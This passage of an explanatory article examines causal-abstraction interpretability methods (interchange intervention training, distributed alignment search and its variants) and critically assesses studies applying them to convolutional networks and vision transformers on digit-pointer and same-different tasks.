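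Assume that all ten digits are equally common in every position, that the researcher picks base and source at random, and that the swap stays within one quadrant. The pointer selects the top right 40 per cent of the time. In the other 60 per cent, replacing the top-right digit doesn't matter. Even when it does matter, the source has the same digit one time in ten. The baseline is therefore:

top right: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

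The pointer selects each of the bottom positions 30 per cent of the time, so for each of them:

bottom left or bottom right: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73

If we swap the pointer, the answer stays the same when both pointers select the same position. The chance of that is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. Otherwise the two positions still contain the same digit one time in ten:

top left: 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.406

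The average over the four variables is 0.6265, so a swap with no effect scores about 63 per cent.

In the real images, digits aren't equally common in every position, because some were withheld. Under the sampling rules that Zhang and colleagues describe, the average becomes 63.5 per cent for training images and 66.2 per cent for test images. If swaps always move a digit to a different quadrant, the averages are about 62 and 59 per cent. The standard network's 88.80 per cent on training images is therefore roughly 70 per cent of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

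The best results compare well with this baseline. With same-quadrant swaps, about 34 per cent of test swaps should change the answer, and the typed network failed on 5.15 per cent of all test swaps. Even if all those failures were on swaps that should have changed the answer, the network got about 85 per cent of such swaps right.

The baseline assumes a network that answers correctly without a swap, but the standard network got every test image wrong even without one. The baseline therefore can't be used in the same way for this network's IIA of 20.60 per cent on test images. That low score mostly reflects the network's wrong answers and gives little separate information about its internal structure.

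### Which swaps did the study score?

These calculations depend on how the researchers chose their pairs. Neither the paper nor the introduction to its code, *Codebase for Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), explains how they were chosen for the pointer puzzle. For a separate language task, Geiger and colleagues tried to make half of the training swaps change the right answer. In the navigation task, they found that the choice of pairs affected performance, and left the question for later research.

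We can partly infer the rule from the scores. Swapping the same quadrant from one training image into another produces almost the same thing as an ordinary training image. The standard network gets 99.10 per cent of those right, so its IIA should be about 99 per cent, but the paper reports 88.80. A same-quadrant swap between two test images leaves only withheld digits for the pointer to select. The network gets all such images wrong, so its IIA should be close to 0, but the paper reports 20.60.

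Swaps between different quadrants would explain both scores. We calculate that 11 per cent of such swaps between training images put a withheld digit in the position the pointer selects, and 22 per cent of those between test images put in that position a digit that was allowed there during training. A network that fails on withheld digits and succeeds on all others would then have an IIA of about 89 per cent on training images and 22 per cent on test images, close to the published scores.

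However, this rule doesn't fit the untyped network, whose 99.47 per cent on training images is what we would expect from same-quadrant swaps. Geiger and colleagues may have scored some rows of their table differently from others. If so, the standard network's 88.80 per cent and the untyped network's 99.47 per cent are not directly comparable.

### A digit variable or a piece of the picture?

Geiger and colleagues describe their high-level model as a near-perfect abstraction of their best network. This is right by their definition, but it doesn't mean they found a place where the network represents "7" as such.

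Each unit in the max-pooling layer responds to a window of only 11 by 11 pixels, and a digit image is 28 by 28, so no unit can respond to the whole digit. By this layer, the network has applied one set of filters to the picture and kept the strongest responses. The 6,400 numbers in a quadrant contain the digit in roughly the sense that the pixels do, and later layers still have to recognise it.

Swapping a quadrant at this layer is therefore nearly the same as pasting a quadrant of one picture into another. The two differ only at the edges, where a unit's window can reach up to five pixels into the neighbouring cell. A network that answered correctly on every possible grid would pass this test almost automatically, whatever its later layers did.

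The scores are consistent with this. For the three networks that did well on the test images, accuracy and IIA differ by at most 1.1 points. In the paper's language task, by contrast, data augmentation gave excellent accuracy but very low IIA. The researchers had aligned a whole phrase with the internal state above a single verb, so swapping that state was very different from swapping the words.

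The pointer experiment supports the claim that the later layers treat the four regions of the picture as separate inputs and combine them according to the rule. It gives little evidence that the network identifies all four digits before selecting one. The network could instead use the pointer to pick out a region and then recognise the digit there. Both procedures would give the same results for every swap at this layer.

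To tell them apart, we would need a successful alignment after the network has recognised the digits but before it has selected one. Geiger and colleagues report that aligning layers closer to the output did not work. They suggest that the quadrants must lie directly above their digits because convolutions are local, but they don't test why the later layers failed.

One possible explanation is the dimensions of ResNet-18. After the first group of residual blocks, the part of the image that can affect a unit is 43 pixels wide, which is wider than a cell of the grid. After the second group it is 99 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole image. The maps also shrink, from 20 by 20 to 10 by 10, then 5 by 5 and 3 by 3, and a 5 by 5 map can't be divided into four equal quadrants. Information from different digits can therefore mix, which makes a unit's position a less reliable indication of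 what it contains.

Alternatively, the four digit variables may never exist together in a later layer. Only one digit affects the answer, so the network can discard the other three as soon as it has used the pointer. The failed alignments don't distinguish between these explanations, because they show only that dividing the later layers by position didn't work. The digits could still be present in some other form.

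### Intervention training since 2022

Tools for such experiments have improved. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for intervening on neural networks, supports convolutional networks as well as transformers. But few studies appear to have used intervention training on image classifiers, and the most developed recent one uses it for a different purpose.

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) train a separate explainer to explain in words why a classifier gave its answer, while keeping the classifier fixed. The classifiers take an image and a text together and judge whether a meme is offensive, judge whether an image supports a statement, or answer a question about an image.

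The explainer passes the classifier's internal state for an image and its text to GPT-2, a small language model, which writes an explanation. Another component turns GPT-2's word scores back into a vector. A copy of the classifier's final layers then has to predict the original classifier's answer from that vector.

In each step of intervention training, the researchers randomly choose 20 per cent of the neurons in the original final layers and the matching neurons in the copy. They transfer those neurons' values from one input to another in both networks, and train the explainer to reduce the difference between the resulting outputs. Another part of the loss keeps the copy's weights close to the original's.

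This procedure compares two neural networks. It uses no human-readable causal model and no variable such as "storm" or "black and white". A good match means the two networks respond alike to the same swaps, but it doesn't show which concepts either of them uses.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measure success by changing the classifier's internal state until its answer changes, then checking whether the explainer's answer changes in the same way. Their main score combines this agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer produces a usable answer. They tested four classifiers on three datasets, and in 10 of the 12 combinations the full method scored higher than all the versions that left out parts of the loss.

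The effect varied a lot. On memes, adding the swaps and the weight matching raised the score from 40.69 to 51.50 with the classifier VisualBERT, but lowered it from 45.23 to 25.06 with the classifier FLAVA. The comparison adds both parts of the loss at once, so it doesn't show how much the swaps contribute by themselves. All the runs used the same random seed.

In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and the explainer generated "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a shortcut. That would be useful to know, but the explanation alone doesn't establish it. Someone would have to colour the picture, or change the part of the internal state that carries colour, and see whether the classifier's answer changed.

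The formal argument leaves the same gap. The proof that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier relies on an idealised two-neuron case, in which the explainer passes the classifier's internal state through unchanged. Even then, the copied layers receive GPT-2's scores for all possible words, and those scores can carry information that doesn't appear in the sentence GPT-2 writes. For one antisemitic meme, the explainer matched the classifier's verdict of "offensive", but its explanation was that the meme promoted negative stereotypes about Muslims.

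## How is a concept found when it is spread over many neurons?

The pointer puzzle allowed a simple alignment because each digit stayed in its own quadrant. Most visual concepts aren't confined to one region. Background colour affects nearly every position in a feature map, and the activations at one position may depend on colour, shape and texture. Copying a region's activations from one image to another therefore transfers everything the network has computed about that region. Copying single neurons doesn't isolate a concept either if each neuron responds to several.

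*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for concepts spread over many neurons. DAS looks for directions in activation space, which are weighted mixtures of neurons, and swaps the network's state only along those directions.

### Two concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers read two concepts from them. The first concept is the sum of the neurons' values, which lies along the direction (1, 1). The second concept is the first neuron's value minus the second's, which lies along (1, −1). The neurons' values are (3, 1) on the base image and (2, 4) on the source image.

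| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| source | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| base with neuron 1 from the source | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| base with the sum from the source | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Copying neuron 1 changes both concepts, giving a sum of 3 and a difference of 1, values that neither image has. Copying neuron 2 instead gives (3, 4), with a sum of 7 and a difference of −1. In the last row, the state (4, 2) has the source's sum and the base's difference, although neither neuron has the value it had on either image. The layer therefore represents the concepts separately, but a researcher who tried only the two single-neuron swaps might conclude that it doesn't.

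Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the choice of directions decides whether a causal model passes. Their network computes logical AND, like the one in the first section, but its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94 × (first input) − 0.34 × (second input)

h2 = 0.34 × (first input) + 0.94 × (second input)

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

Without any swaps, the network answers correctly for all four inputs. If we then swap h1 as if it carried the first input, with (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, the high-level model predicts "true", but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as false. By our calculation, 2 of the 32 possible swaps fail, giving an IIA of 93.75 per cent. If we first rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates equal the two inputs, and all 32 swaps succeed.

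### Rotate, swap, rotate back

DAS multiplies the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which turns the coordinate axes without stretching anything. It replaces some of the resulting coordinates with those of the source image, then turns the axes back so that the later layers can continue as usual. With h_b for the base state and h_s for the source state, the new state is:

h_new = Rᵀ [(1 − m) ∘ R h_b + m ∘ R h_s]

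The list m has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Rᵀ, the transpose of R, undoes R. In the two-neuron example, the rows of R are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2. R turns the base into (2.83, 1.41) and the source into (4.24, −1.41). With m = (1, 0), the mixed state is (4.24, 1.41), and applying Rᵀ to it gives (4, 2).

We knew the directions in that example, but in a trained network nobody does. DAS therefore starts with an arbitrary R and improves it by gradient descent. For each pair of images, the high-level model supplies the answer that should follow the swap. The algorithm performs the swap, lets the network finish its computation, and adjusts R to make that answer more probable:

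Loss(R) = Σ CE(H(b, with V taken from s), N(b, with the chosen coordinates taken from s)), summed over training pairs

The pointer study used nearly the same loss, but it fixed the alignment and changed the network's weights. DAS changes only the alignment, so the result describes the network as it was. The loss depends only on outputs and doesn't specify what the swapped coordinates should represent, so DAS can find any directions that produce the predicted answers.

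Gradient descent also avoids testing every option. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, and infinitely many ways to choose directions.

### What the learned directions hold

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on the task from the first section, comparing two pairs of objects, but used random vectors as the objects instead of pictures. They trained a three-layer network to 100 per cent accuracy and tested whether it computes two intermediate variables, one for each pair, that represent whether the objects in that pair match.

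In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A direct search for the best alignment with whole neurons reached 60 per cent, and rounding the learned rotation to the nearest neurons gave 73. The direct search was a weak baseline because it tried only groups of neighbouring neurons, and the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary.

The directions could produce a perfect score by carrying either the relation "these two match" or both objects, from which later layers could compute the relation. The researchers therefore fixed the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace it had found, to look for the identity of the first object. The IIA was 51 per cent, so in this network the directions seem to carry the relation and not the objects.

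The same check gave a different result for BERT, again on judging whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace that seemed to carry the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", with an IIA of 100 per cent. But a second rotation could split that subspace into the identities of the two words with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent, so it stored each word separately rather than the relation between them. The same could happen in an image network with a variable such as "the two objects have the same colour".

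### Learning how many coordinates to swap

In the original method, the user decides how many 1s the list m contains. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this choice with Boundless DAS, which learns the number together with the rotation. The list now contains values between 0 and 1. For a variable that occupies the coordinates from a to b, the entry for coordinate k is:

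m_k = σ((k − a) ÷ β) × σ((b − k) ÷ β), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For example, let a be 0, b be 10 and β be 1. Coordinate 8 then takes 88 per cent of its value from the source, and coordinate 12 takes 12 per cent. Because the edge is gradual, a small shift in b slightly changes the network's output, and gradient descent can use that change to adjust b. Training slowly lowers β. When β reaches 0.1, coordinate 8 comes almost entirely from the source and coordinate 12 almost entirely from the base. For the final test, the researchers round every entry to 0 or 1.

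They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of judging whether a price lies between two limits. Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Two high-level models that compare the price with a limit had an IIA of at least 85 per cent, and two others peaked at about 72 per cent. Random rotations gave about 50 per cent for the first two models and 60 for the others, so the others peaked only about 12 points above that baseline.

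Other versions reduce the computation needed for the rotation or make it more flexible. *RAVEL* (2024) learns only the directions it will swap, not the whole matrix. Lepori and colleagues, who used DAS on vision transformers, learn a mask that can select any of the rotated coordinates. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) have the user list the possible answers and state which one a swap should produce. The method then reads its training targets from the frozen network, so it needs no correct labels or complete high-level model. In tests on language models, it performed about as well as ordinary supervised alignment. Muratore and Mathis keep the alignment linear because, they argue, a good score is weaker evidence when the alignment is non-linear.

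The *pyvene* library includes the original version of DAS, a version that needs less compute, and Boundless DAS. Its paper compares DAS with a linear probe on a language model that had to continue a sentence about John or Sarah with "he" or "she". The probe could read the gender almost perfectly at nearly every layer and word position, but using DAS to swap a single learned direction worked at far fewer. Stanford NLP's *Introduction to pyvene* lists a tutorial on a ResNet. Support for models that combine images and text was less complete at first. In December 2023, *Intervening on Vision-Language Models* (Arora, 2023) offered interventions on the part of one such model that writes the answer, but not yet on the part that encodes the image.

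### A student project on ResNet-18

We know of only one DAS experiment on a convolutional network, Bunnapradist's 2024 Stanford course project, *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*. Bunnapradist fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on three invented classes, with 400 computer-drawn images of each.

| Class | Shapes | Background |
|---|---|---|
| blicket | purple circle, green square | yellow |
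| dax | purple circle, red triangle | pink |
| wug | green square, red triangle | light blue |

The network classified all the training and test images correctly. Bunnapradist then made 60 pairs of images for each of three attributes. In each pair, the source is the base image with one attribute changed to match another class. For example, the base might be a blicket and the source the same picture with a pink background. After the swap, the network should answer "dax". The IIA was 95 per cent for background colour, 76 per cent for shape colour and 68 per cent for shape type.

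Bunnapradist concludes that the network relied most on the background, and treats this as a shortcut. This is plausible because a circle and a square together cover less than 3 per cent of the picture, and the random cropping used in training can cut off a shape but can't remove the background.

The scores themselves are weaker evidence. In the training images, the background alone identifies the class, as does the pair of shape types or the pair of shape colours, so "pink background" and "dax" are true of exactly the same images. Since DAS learns from outputs, it may have found directions that carry evidence for the class in general rather than the colour of the background. A variable equivalent to the answer is easy to find. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which studies how the language model GPT-2 adds three numbers, a variable holding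 the complete sum had a perfect IIA at every layer.

The choice of pairs makes this harder to rule out. Every swap should change the answer, so a swap with no effect scores 0 per cent, and even 68 per cent shows that the swaps did something. But the test includes no pairs where the answer should stay the same, so it doesn't penalise a subspace that carries too much information. If we replaced the layer's entire state, the network would give its ordinary answer for the source image, and it would pass whenever it called a blicket on a pink background a dax. The project doesn't report how the network classifies the edited images without a swap. If the network classifies nearly all of them by their background, that would show reliance on the background more directly than DAS does. An IIA of 95 per cent would then be weak evidence that the background has its own subspace.

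Another problem is that the paper describes only one set of pairs for each attribute and mentions no separate set for scoring the rotation after training. The images don't repeat those used to train the classifier, but the rotation may still have been scored on the pairs it was trained on. At its narrowest point, just before the classifier, ResNet-18 has 512 numbers, so a single direction has 512 adjustable weights to fit 60 pairs. Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 training pairs for layers of 16 or 32 neurons. The scores may therefore be too high, though the two lower ones show that the search couldn't fit everything.

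There were only 60 pairs, so the gap of about five pairs between shape colour and shape type could easily be chance. The gap of about eleven pairs between background colour and shape colour is harder to explain by chance.

The paper also doesn't report which layer it used or how many coordinates it swapped. Its architecture table lists blocks that add up to 50 layers instead of 18. One worked example turns a blicket's square into a triangle and gives "wug" as the predicted answer, but a circle and a triangle make a dax. One figure caption correctly gives "wug" as the answer when a blicket's circle becomes a triangle. Another describes a swap between a dax and a blicket but gives a wug as the base image. These may be only writing errors, but they leave some doubt about which answers counted as correct.

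We found no later, larger DAS study of a convolutional network. A related experiment in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) avoids two of these problems. It uses an object detector trained to sort objects into eight classes by hue, with shapes assigned at random so that shape can't reveal the class. It fits an operation on a middle layer that should have the effect of shifting the hue, instead of swapping states between images. The researchers fitted the operation on 40 scenes, leaving one size of hue shift out of the fitting, and tested it on 80 other scenes.

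### Layers, positions, subspace size and held-out pairs

Anyone who uses DAS has to make several choices that can change the score without any change in the network.

The choice of layer matters most in the equality experiment. With eight directions for each variable, the IIA was 100 per cent in the first layer, 57 in the second and 50 in the third. By then, the network had probably combined the two relations into its answer and no longer kept them apart. A layer can also come too early, before the network has computed the variable, so a low score at one layer doesn't show that the variable is absent from the network. If a researcher tries many layers, the best score will be somewhat inflated.

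In a convolutional network, we must also choose positions. The layer used in the pointer study has 64 maps of 20 by 20, or 25,600 numbers, and a full rotation would need about 655 million entries. Learning one rotation of the 64 values at each position and applying it everywhere needs only 4,096. That suits background colour, but it would change the colours of all objects at once. To change only the object on the left, we must limit the swap to the positions that carry its colour. If we include too few, the old colour remains elsewhere and the score falls. Including too many also moves other properties, which lowers the score only if some pairs differ in those properties.

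As a control, Wu and colleagues also tried the swap at a word that comes before the price in Alpaca's prompt, where it should fail. Early convolutional layers allow the same control, because a unit can't encode the colour of an object outside its receptive field.

A larger subspace usually makes it easier to get a high score. In the equality network with 16 neurons per layer, the IIA in the first layer rose from 88 per cent with one direction per variable to 97 with two and 100 with eight. The study of addition in GPT-2 found stable results for 64, 128 and 256 directions. In BERT's eleventh layer, however, going from 128 to 256 directions per variable lowered the IIA for a model with two variables from 92 to 86 per cent. One sensible approach is to report scores for several sizes and prefer the smallest size at which the score stops rising. A wider layer can also raise the score. When Geiger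 and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, the score stayed at chance in small networks but rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

Testing on held-out pairs shows whether the rotation works on examples it wasn't trained on. The published scores for the equality task are for training data, although the researchers also made 19,200 test pairs. Scoring on training data probably made little difference, because there were 640,000 training pairs and so few neurons. Later papers, including *Model Alignment Search* (2025) and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), define IIA on new interventions.

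Testing a rotation on new pairs of images may not be enough to show that it has found a concept. A rotation trained to turn yellow backgrounds into pink ones could succeed on thousands of new yellow and pink pictures without capturing background colour in general. Testing it on colours left out of its training would be more informative, provided the network responds to them predictably.

Chance also affects the result, because gradient descent can get stuck on a poor rotation. Both Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and reported the best run. Wu and colleagues argue that the aim is to find the best available alignment, so a failed search is not evidence that no good alignment exists. Reporting the best run is reasonable if researchers select it on one set of pairs and score it on another. Using the same pairs for both tends to inflate the score.

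## Do vision transformers compare objects by shape and colour?

Two stars are the same, and so are two crosses, although a star looks nothing like a cross. A network that has learned "same" as a general relation therefore has to compare objects, not just recognise them. Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can do this. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) cites a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants succeeded at a same-different task and neural networks failed, as well as several recent studies in which networks did badly on visual versions of the task. Most of this research tests only whether a network answers correctly on new images. Lepori and colleagues instead used DAS and other interventions to find out which procedure vision transformers use.

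### The two tasks and their causal models

In the simpler task, called discrimination, an image shows two objects on a white background. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, which gives 256 possible objects. The right answer is "same" if both the shape and the colour match, and "different" otherwise. The high-level model is:

S = whether shape 1 equals shape 2

C = whether colour 1 equals colour 2

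answer = "same" if S and C are both true

In the harder task, relational match-to-sample, each image contains two pairs of objects. One pair is always in the top left corner and the other can be anywhere else. The right answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Many animals can do the easier task, but animals and children under six struggle with this one.

The high-level model for the harder task is the same as in the first section's example with two pairs of shapes. It judges each pair, then compares the two judgements. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also uses this procedure as an example, and points out that the procedure describes a trained network only if we first change the coordinates for the network's activations, as DAS does with its rotation.

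Each task has 6,400 training, 6,400 validation and 6,400 test images, half of them "same". The objects are 21 to 28 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel image, and each fits into one or four patches.

Lepori and colleagues compared six vision transformers, each with 12 layers numbered from 0 to 11. Five had already been trained on other images. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, and another network to classify the labelled photographs of ImageNet. DINO and DINOv2 had learned, without labels, to give consistent outputs for altered versions of the same picture, and MAE to fill in missing patches. The sixth network started from random weights. The researchers then trained all six on each task for up to 200 epochs. The table gives their percentage accuracy on test images.

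| Earlier training | Images in earlier training | Discrimination | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 million | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| none | 0 | 80.5 | 50.1 |

Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the network without earlier training learned nothing useful about pairs.

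### Attention within objects, then between them

If a network first works out what each object is and then compares them, its early layers should mostly combine patches of the same object. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which are separate attention operations with their own learned weights. For each head and each object, Lepori and colleagues calculated:

score = attention from the object's patches to patches outside it ÷ attention from the object's patches to all patches

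They excluded the CLS token, took the higher of the two objects' scores for each image, and averaged these over 1,000 images. A score near 0 means the head works within objects, and a score near 1 means it connects them with the rest of the image.

In the CLIP network, heads that attend within objects dominate the first half of the layers, and heads that attend more widely dominate the second half. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages. Attention within objects peaks at layer 3. Attention between the two objects being compared peaks at layer 6 in the discrimination task and at layer 5 in the task with pairs. In the task with pairs, attention between the two pairs peaks later still, as the high-level model would suggest.

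In one head in layer 1, attention runs from left to right between the patches of each object. In a head in layer 5, all four patches of an object attend to one another, and in a head in layer 6, they attend to the other object. These are only three heads, which the researchers picked at random.

DINOv2 also has the two stages, though less cleanly, and the ImageNet network has them loosely. DINO and MAE mix both kinds of attention throughout, and the network trained from scratch on discrimination has almost no heads that attend within objects.

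However, a network can do well on these tasks without a visible division into stages, and having the stages doesn't ensure that it will succeed on unfamiliar images. MAE scored 98.0 per cent on discrimination without them and did better than the ImageNet network on pairs. DINOv2 kept its two stages on the realistic images made in Blender but answered no better than chance.

Attention weights also show only which tokens can exchange information, not what they exchange. Testing the claim that the early layers produce representations of shape and colour therefore requires an intervention.

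### Swapping the colour of one object

Suppose the base image shows an orange square and a brown square, so the answer is "different". The source image shows a brown circle and another object, and its answer is also "different". DAS looks for a subspace that carries colour and uses it to replace the orange square's colour with the brown circle's. Under the high-level model, the base should now count as two brown squares, so the answer should change to "same".

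This is a good design because the answer for both images is "different". If a subspace carried only the network's answer, swapping it would replace "different" with "different", and the subspace would fail the test. In the student project on ResNet-18, by contrast, a subspace that carried the class could have passed.

Lepori and colleagues also made pairs in the other direction, where both images start as "same" and the swap gives one object in the base image a colour that its partner doesn't have. They trained the rotation on 2,000 pairs, with a penalty for swapping more coordinates, and scored it on pairs made from the networks' test images.

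When an object covered four patches, the researchers used the same rotation for all four. They shuffled the source object's patches during training, so the upper right patch of the base object might receive its new colour from the lower left patch of the source object. This can work only if every patch has information about the whole object, which is especially demanding for shape because a quarter of a star isn't enough to determine that the object is a star. In the final test, each patch received information from the patch in the same position.

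In the early layers of CLIP, these swaps worked for both shape and colour, on both tasks. DINOv2 gave similar results, but shape and colour were less separable in the other networks. From layer 5 on, swapping the subspaces in CLIP's object tokens worked no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

As in the student project, a swap with no effect would score 0, not 50 per cent. A swap that only damaged the object would probably make the two objects look different, so the network would always answer "different". The swap would then score 50 per cent, because it would succeed on every pair that should become "different" and fail on every pair that should become "same". The late layers' scores are therefore consistent with swaps that damage the object or have no effect.

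In the task with pairs, a subspace that carries the final answer would also score about 50 per cent. The source image has the opposite answer to the base image about half the time, so the subspace would pass the test in those cases and fail it in the rest. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this is why the score stays near 50 per cent in deep layers.

As a control, they took the information from the wrong object in the source image. This never flipped the answer more often than chance, so the successful swaps depend on the particular object, not on something all the tokens share.

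The control doesn't test whether colour moves without shape. That test requires source objects that also differ in shape, like the brown circle in this example. For discrimination, the written description of the pairs specifies the source object's colour but not its shape. The other task provides clearer evidence because its source object comes from the other pair, so it will usually differ in both attributes.

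### One comparison or two?

The swaps support the part of the high-level model that represents each object's shape and colour. That model also has separate variables for whether the shapes match and whether the colours match, which these swaps don't test.

A network could instead combine each object's shape and colour into one vector and check whether the two vectors are alike. Changing the colour subspace would change the vector and affect the answer just as it does in a network that compares shape and colour separately. Both procedures would give the same result for every swap in this study. Similarly, no swap in the pointer puzzle could show whether the network recognised all the digits before selecting one.

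An interchange intervention on the variable S could separate the two procedures. The base would have matching colours but different shapes, and the source would have matching shapes but different colours, so the answer to both is "different". If the network compares shape and colour separately, copying only the value of S from the source to the base makes both variables true, and the answer should become "same". If the network computes only a single verdict, the only value to copy is "different", and the answer should not change. Lepori and colleagues don't report this test, so we know that their best networks represent shape and colour separately within each object, but not that they compare them separately.

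### Inserting colours that no object has

The subspaces also allow a test of how the network compares objects. If it has memorised which of the 256 objects go together, it should fail on objects with colours that weren't in its training data, whereas if it compares whatever the subspaces contain, it should still succeed.

The researchers replaced the contents of the colour subspace, or the shape subspace, in both objects. To turn a "different" image into a "same" one, they inserted the same new vector in both. To turn "same" into "different", they inserted two new vectors. They made these vectors in four ways:

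| Method | How the new vector is made | Result in CLIP on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| sum | add the vectors of two known objects | works best |
| interpolation | average the vectors of two known objects | works less well |
| sampling | draw each coordinate separately, from a normal distribution fitted to known vectors | rarely works |
| random | draw each coordinate from a standard normal distribution | doesn't work |

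All the methods did best in layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the comparison is abstract to a limited degree, since it doesn't depend on memorised objects but can't handle arbitrary vectors. Their conference abstract uses the phrase "somewhat abstract visual relations".

The difference between the first two rows is odd, because the average of two objects' vectors is half their sum, so the two have the same direction and differ only in length. The network's success must therefore depend partly on how long the vectors are. Two sums also lie twice as far apart as the corresponding averages, which may make it easier to produce a "different" answer. Separate scores for changes from "same" to "different" and from "different" to "same" would show whether this is the reason.

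The last two rows may also understate how general the comparison is. In networks where an object covers four patches, the researchers put the same sampled vector in all four, but they used a separate vector for each patch when testing sums and averages. Drawing each coordinate separately removes any correlations between coordinates. A failure could therefore mean either that the comparison doesn't extend to new colours or that no colour would produce such a state.

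### A direction for "same"

The task with pairs has an intermediate variable that discrimination lacks, the verdict on each pair. At every layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to read from a pair's tokens whether its two objects were the same. The weights of such a probe define one direction for "same" and another for "different". To change the verdict on a matching pair, they added the second direction to the tokens of that pair:

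h_new = h + d_different

Changing one verdict changes whether the two verdicts agree, so the network's answer should flip.

In the CLIP network, the probe read the verdict from the object tokens most accurately around layer 5 and stayed accurate in all later layers. Adding the direction reliably flipped the answer at layer 5, but its success dropped sharply after that. As a control, the researchers added the "same" direction to pairs that were already the same, and the "different" direction to pairs that were already different. This had little effect at any layer.

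Attention within pairs also peaks at layer 5 in this task. This may mean that the network forms the two judgements there and passes them on, leaving a record in the object tokens.

This is better evidence of a real relation variable than a high DAS score would be. In BERT, a subspace that seemed to carry the relation between two words turned out to carry the words themselves. The added vector here can't carry the identities of particular objects, because it is the same for every image. If it makes the network label both matching stars and matching crosses "different", the network must have a state for that relation that doesn't depend on the objects' appearance.

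The intervention worked very well in DINOv2, but much less well in DINO, MAE and the ImageNet network. Halving or doubling the length of the added vector didn't help much in DINO or the ImageNet network. The three networks where the intervention worked less well still answer 88 to 93 per cent of the pair questions correctly, so they must compare the pairs somehow. They may represent "same" differently for different kinds of objects, or store the result in tokens that the researchers didn't change.

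### Do separable attributes help with new combinations?

If a network stores shape and colour separately, it should be able to judge a purple heart after seeing purple crosses and green hearts. To test this, Lepori and colleagues trained the six networks again on only 32 of the 256 objects, so that each shape appeared in two colours. They then tested the networks on familiar objects, on unfamiliar combinations of familiar shapes and colours, and on entirely new shapes and colours. They measured separability by averaging each network's best DAS scores for shape and for colour.

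In both tasks, networks with more separable attributes did better on all three kinds of test images. On pairs with unfamiliar combinations, for example, CLIP scored 98.3 per cent and DINOv2 94.7, while the other pretrained networks scored between 84.0 and 85.3.

This correlation doesn't show that separable attributes cause the better results. It rests on six networks, and only five for the task with pairs, which left out the network trained from scratch. The two networks with the most separable attributes were also trained on at least ten times as many images as any other. Training on more images could improve both separability and generalisation without either affecting the other.

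The two measures also overlap, because some of the images used for DAS contain the unfamiliar combinations. A network that can't process them will tend to get a lower DAS score as well. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and call the correlation "not extremely surprising".

We can learn little about combinations from the discrimination results. In four of the six networks, the published accuracies for familiar and unfamiliar combinations are identical to the first decimal place. That would be an unlikely coincidence for two separate sets of test images, and may be a copying error. If the figures are right, these four networks handled unfamiliar combinations as well as familiar ones.

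### Building the stages in during training

A stronger test is to give a network the missing structure and see whether it improves. The researchers did this by adding two losses when they trained networks from scratch on the 32 objects.

The disentanglement loss is applied at layer 3. One set of probes predicts an object's shape from half of the coordinates of its tokens, and another predicts its colour from the other half. Training updates the network's weights to reduce the probes' errors, so the network learns to encode shape in one half and colour in the other.

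The pipeline loss rewards attention within objects in layers 3 to 5 and attention between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For the task with two pairs, it also rewards attention between the pairs in layers 8 and 9. It applies to a fixed random selection of heads in each of these layers. The loss is the average of 1 minus the attention score, so it is zero when all the attention in those heads follows the intended pattern.

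The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Added loss | Familiar combinations | Unfamiliar combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| discrimination | none | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| discrimination | disentanglement | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| discrimination | pipeline | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| two pairs | none | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| two pairs | disentanglement | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| two pairs | pipeline | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| two pairs | both | 94.1 | 77.4 |

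Either loss alone is enough for the discrimination task, but the task with pairs needs both. With only the pipeline loss, accuracy on the task with pairs rose to 66.1 per cent on the training images but stayed at chance on new ones, which looks like memorisation. Lepori and colleagues conclude that a network can fail at either stage, and that fixing only one may not be enough for a harder task.

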